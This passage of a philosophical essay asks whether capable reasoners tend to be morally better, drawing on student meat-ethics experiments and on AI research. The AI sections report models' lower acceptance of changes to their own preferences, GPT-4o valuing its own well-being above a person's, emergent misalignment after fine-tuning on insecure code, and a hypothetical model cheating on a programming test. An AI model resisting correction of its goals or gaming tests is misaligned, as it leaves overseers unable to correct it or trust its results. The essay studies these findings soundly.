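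Another part of the experiment found no effect. The researchers gave students $10 to spend at one campus restaurant, but only a third used it, and 10 per cent of each group chose a meal without meat. Students also weren't assigned to the two groups entirely at random, and all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians.

It is also unclear how much the argument itself contributed. Students who thought eating meat was unethical bought only slightly less of it (the correlation was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in purchases). If the argument had worked by convincing people, we might expect a stronger connection. In Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors gave argument a larger role. A vegetarian teaching assistant or a few sympathetic classmates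 may have made giving up meat look normal.

Singer's article on charity may have had the opposite of the effect he intended. Students who read it agreed less strongly than the others that they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. The researchers suggest that some students may have resented the challenge or seen more clearly how much they would have to give up.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tried to separate some of these influences in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time 730 students on three courses read and discussed Rachels, and about half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Only some of the teaching assistants were vegetarians. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference to their opinions. Opinions changed even among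 students whose teaching assistant said he or she ate meat.

Meat also fell from 51 to 42 per cent of the students' purchases of $4.99 or more, but didn't fall among 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The researchers could trace purchases for only 113 of the students they had taught, which gave them about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the earlier one. The fall may also have been larger among those who saw the film. The promises students made after the discussions showed further signs of social influence. At the end of each discussion, students could anonymously promise not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 5 per cent did so in one class and 79 per cent in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up to announce that they would promise, which seemed to encourage the rest.

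Similar experiments elsewhere have had weaker effects. At Occidental College, Andrew Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about meat's effects on climate and health. The share of the students' lunches and dinners that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (2021) describes a randomised experiment in which a 20-minute documentary made members of the American public much more likely to say they would eat less meat. But a survey 12 days later found no change in what they ate.

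These studies give some support to the claim about tendency. An hour or so of reading and discussion can slightly improve what people do, at least on a question where many are already undecided. But the students needn't have acquired a new final end. Rachels's argument starts from the suffering of animals, and most students presumably disliked suffering before they read him. A Humean can say that they learned how much suffering their lunch involved and adjusted their behaviour to fit what they already cared about. The same article would have given Caligula, who had no such concern, no reason to change what he ate.

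### What AI models prefer

AI models differ from one another in ability far more than professors do, so they might seem to offer a better test. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined 23 language models of different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They also reversed the order of the options so that a habit of choosing the first one wouldn't affect the results. A "preference" here is a pattern in these answers and doesn't assume that the model feels anything.

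The answers vary, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which represents how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better such numbers predict a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

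By this measure, more capable models were more coherent. In most comparisons, the researchers' proxy for capability was a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Measure | How more capable models differed |
|---|---|
| Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) | Rarer, and below 1 per cent in the largest models |
| Preferences among gambles | Closer to expected utility |
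| Answers to open questions | More often the option with the highest utility, though only a little over 60 per cent of the time in the largest models |
| Preference for gaining power by coercion | Weaker, with some exceptions |
| Preference for gaining power without coercion | No clear change |
| Acceptance of future changes to their own preferences | Lower |
| Similarity to other models' preferences | Greater |

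Preferences can be coherent without being decent, as the tormentor and the benefactor showed. Mazeika and colleagues found examples of this in GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. They estimated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

The researchers inferred these exchange rates from the model's answers instead of asking for them directly. They estimated the utility of saving N lives in a country as a × ln(N) + b, and chose the a and b that best fitted the answers. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, saving one Japanese life has the same utility as saving ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. A modest difference between two fitted curves can therefore produce a large ratio of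 lives.

Taken at face value, the results are mixed. The weaker preference for coercion fits the claim that capable reasoners tend to be better. The models' resistance to having their preferences changed fits Bostrom's prediction that intelligent agents will protect their goals, though the researchers say these results contain no evidence that current models actively resist. The researchers suspect that models are growing more similar because they learn from much the same text. Shared text could produce agreement that resembles the convergence Smith once expected, without any model having reasoned its way there.

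The measurements call for caution, partly because most of them record only what a model answers. The study of students suggests that answers can be a poor guide to actions, since a student's stated plan to choose vegetarian food or meat from better farms had a correlation of only −0.22 with the share of meat in what they later bought. The main question put to models also forces a choice between two options, so a model can't reply that it has no preference or that it won't rank lives by nationality. A model might also give coherent answers because it has learned which answers usually go together in human writing, without using any of these preferences to guide what it does. The study of models addresses this worry with open questions, on which models mostly chose what their utilities predicted, but those questions also tested only what models say.

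More capable models weren't more coherent in every respect. Their choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbolic curve better than weaker models' choices did. People tend to discount the future in this way too. Someone who does so may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day. Economists usually treat such reversals as inconsistency over time. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays reverses his preferences in much the same way.

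### Narrow training and wider conduct

Researchers can change one model instead of comparing models that differ in many ways. One method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, including questions about power and society. They could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training hadn't simply disabled their safeguards.

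*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later work that produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The effect appeared in three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and researchers could produce it by training a very small set of added parameters while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

The effect varies between questions, so a fine-tuned model may answer one badly and another well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity that each evaluation question produced in a model before fine-tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming worse in general, but found no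 strong example. The internal changes that fine-tuning produced on the training examples overlapped considerably with those on unrelated questions.

One possible explanation is that a model learns from human writing both what dangerous advice looks like and what sort of person gives it. Training the model to give such advice may then make it more likely to write like that sort of person about everything else. Zhang and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, since they suggest that what a model has already learned affects how far the damage spreads.

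In these models, one bad habit seems to bring others with it, which partly resembles Aristotle's view that the virtues come together. But this links values to each other, not to intelligence. The fine-tuning wasn't meant to weaken the models' reasoning, and a small amount of it turned a mostly helpful model into an often hostile one. If the model's other abilities stayed much the same, the two versions are a modest real example of similar ability serving different ends, as the orthogonality thesis predicts.

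Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's values in the other direction. They simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from American census data, then trained a model to share the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, including in situations the training hadn't covered. Engineers can apparently use similar methods to make a model's values better or worse, so its current values may be better evidence of its recent training than of how well it reasons.

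### Why training makes the results hard to interpret

The larger models that companies release have usually learned from more human writing, and have also had extensive training to be helpful and to avoid harm. If these models show a weaker preference for coercive power, their greater ability may be the cause. Their developers may also have trained them to avoid such power, and more capable models may learn this better. Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations.

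The same problem affects evidence of bad conduct. Suppose a capable model cheats on a programming test. It may have been intelligent enough to see that cheating works, but its training may also have rewarded high scores without checking how it obtained them. A weaker model with the same training might also have cheated if it had been able to find a way, in which case greater ability would have revealed a bad disposition but not created it.

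Researchers could do better by varying capability and values separately. They might take a small model and a large one, train one copy of each towards decent goals and another towards cruel ones, and give all four copies the same opportunities to reflect. If the large model adopted the cruel goals as easily as the small one and kept them as firmly, that would count against the claim that better reasoners tend to be morally better. If only the large model lost the cruel goals, that would support the claim.

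Even the second result would have two possible explanations. The large model might have given up its cruel goals because it reasoned well about them, or because it had absorbed more of the human writing that condemns cruelty. The same problem arises with people, because parents and schools usually teach children to reason and to be kind at the same time. Engineers could in principle leave the moral lessons out of a model's training. But a model that had never read what people approve of, resent or forgive would understand very little about people, and could hardly reason well about how to treat them.
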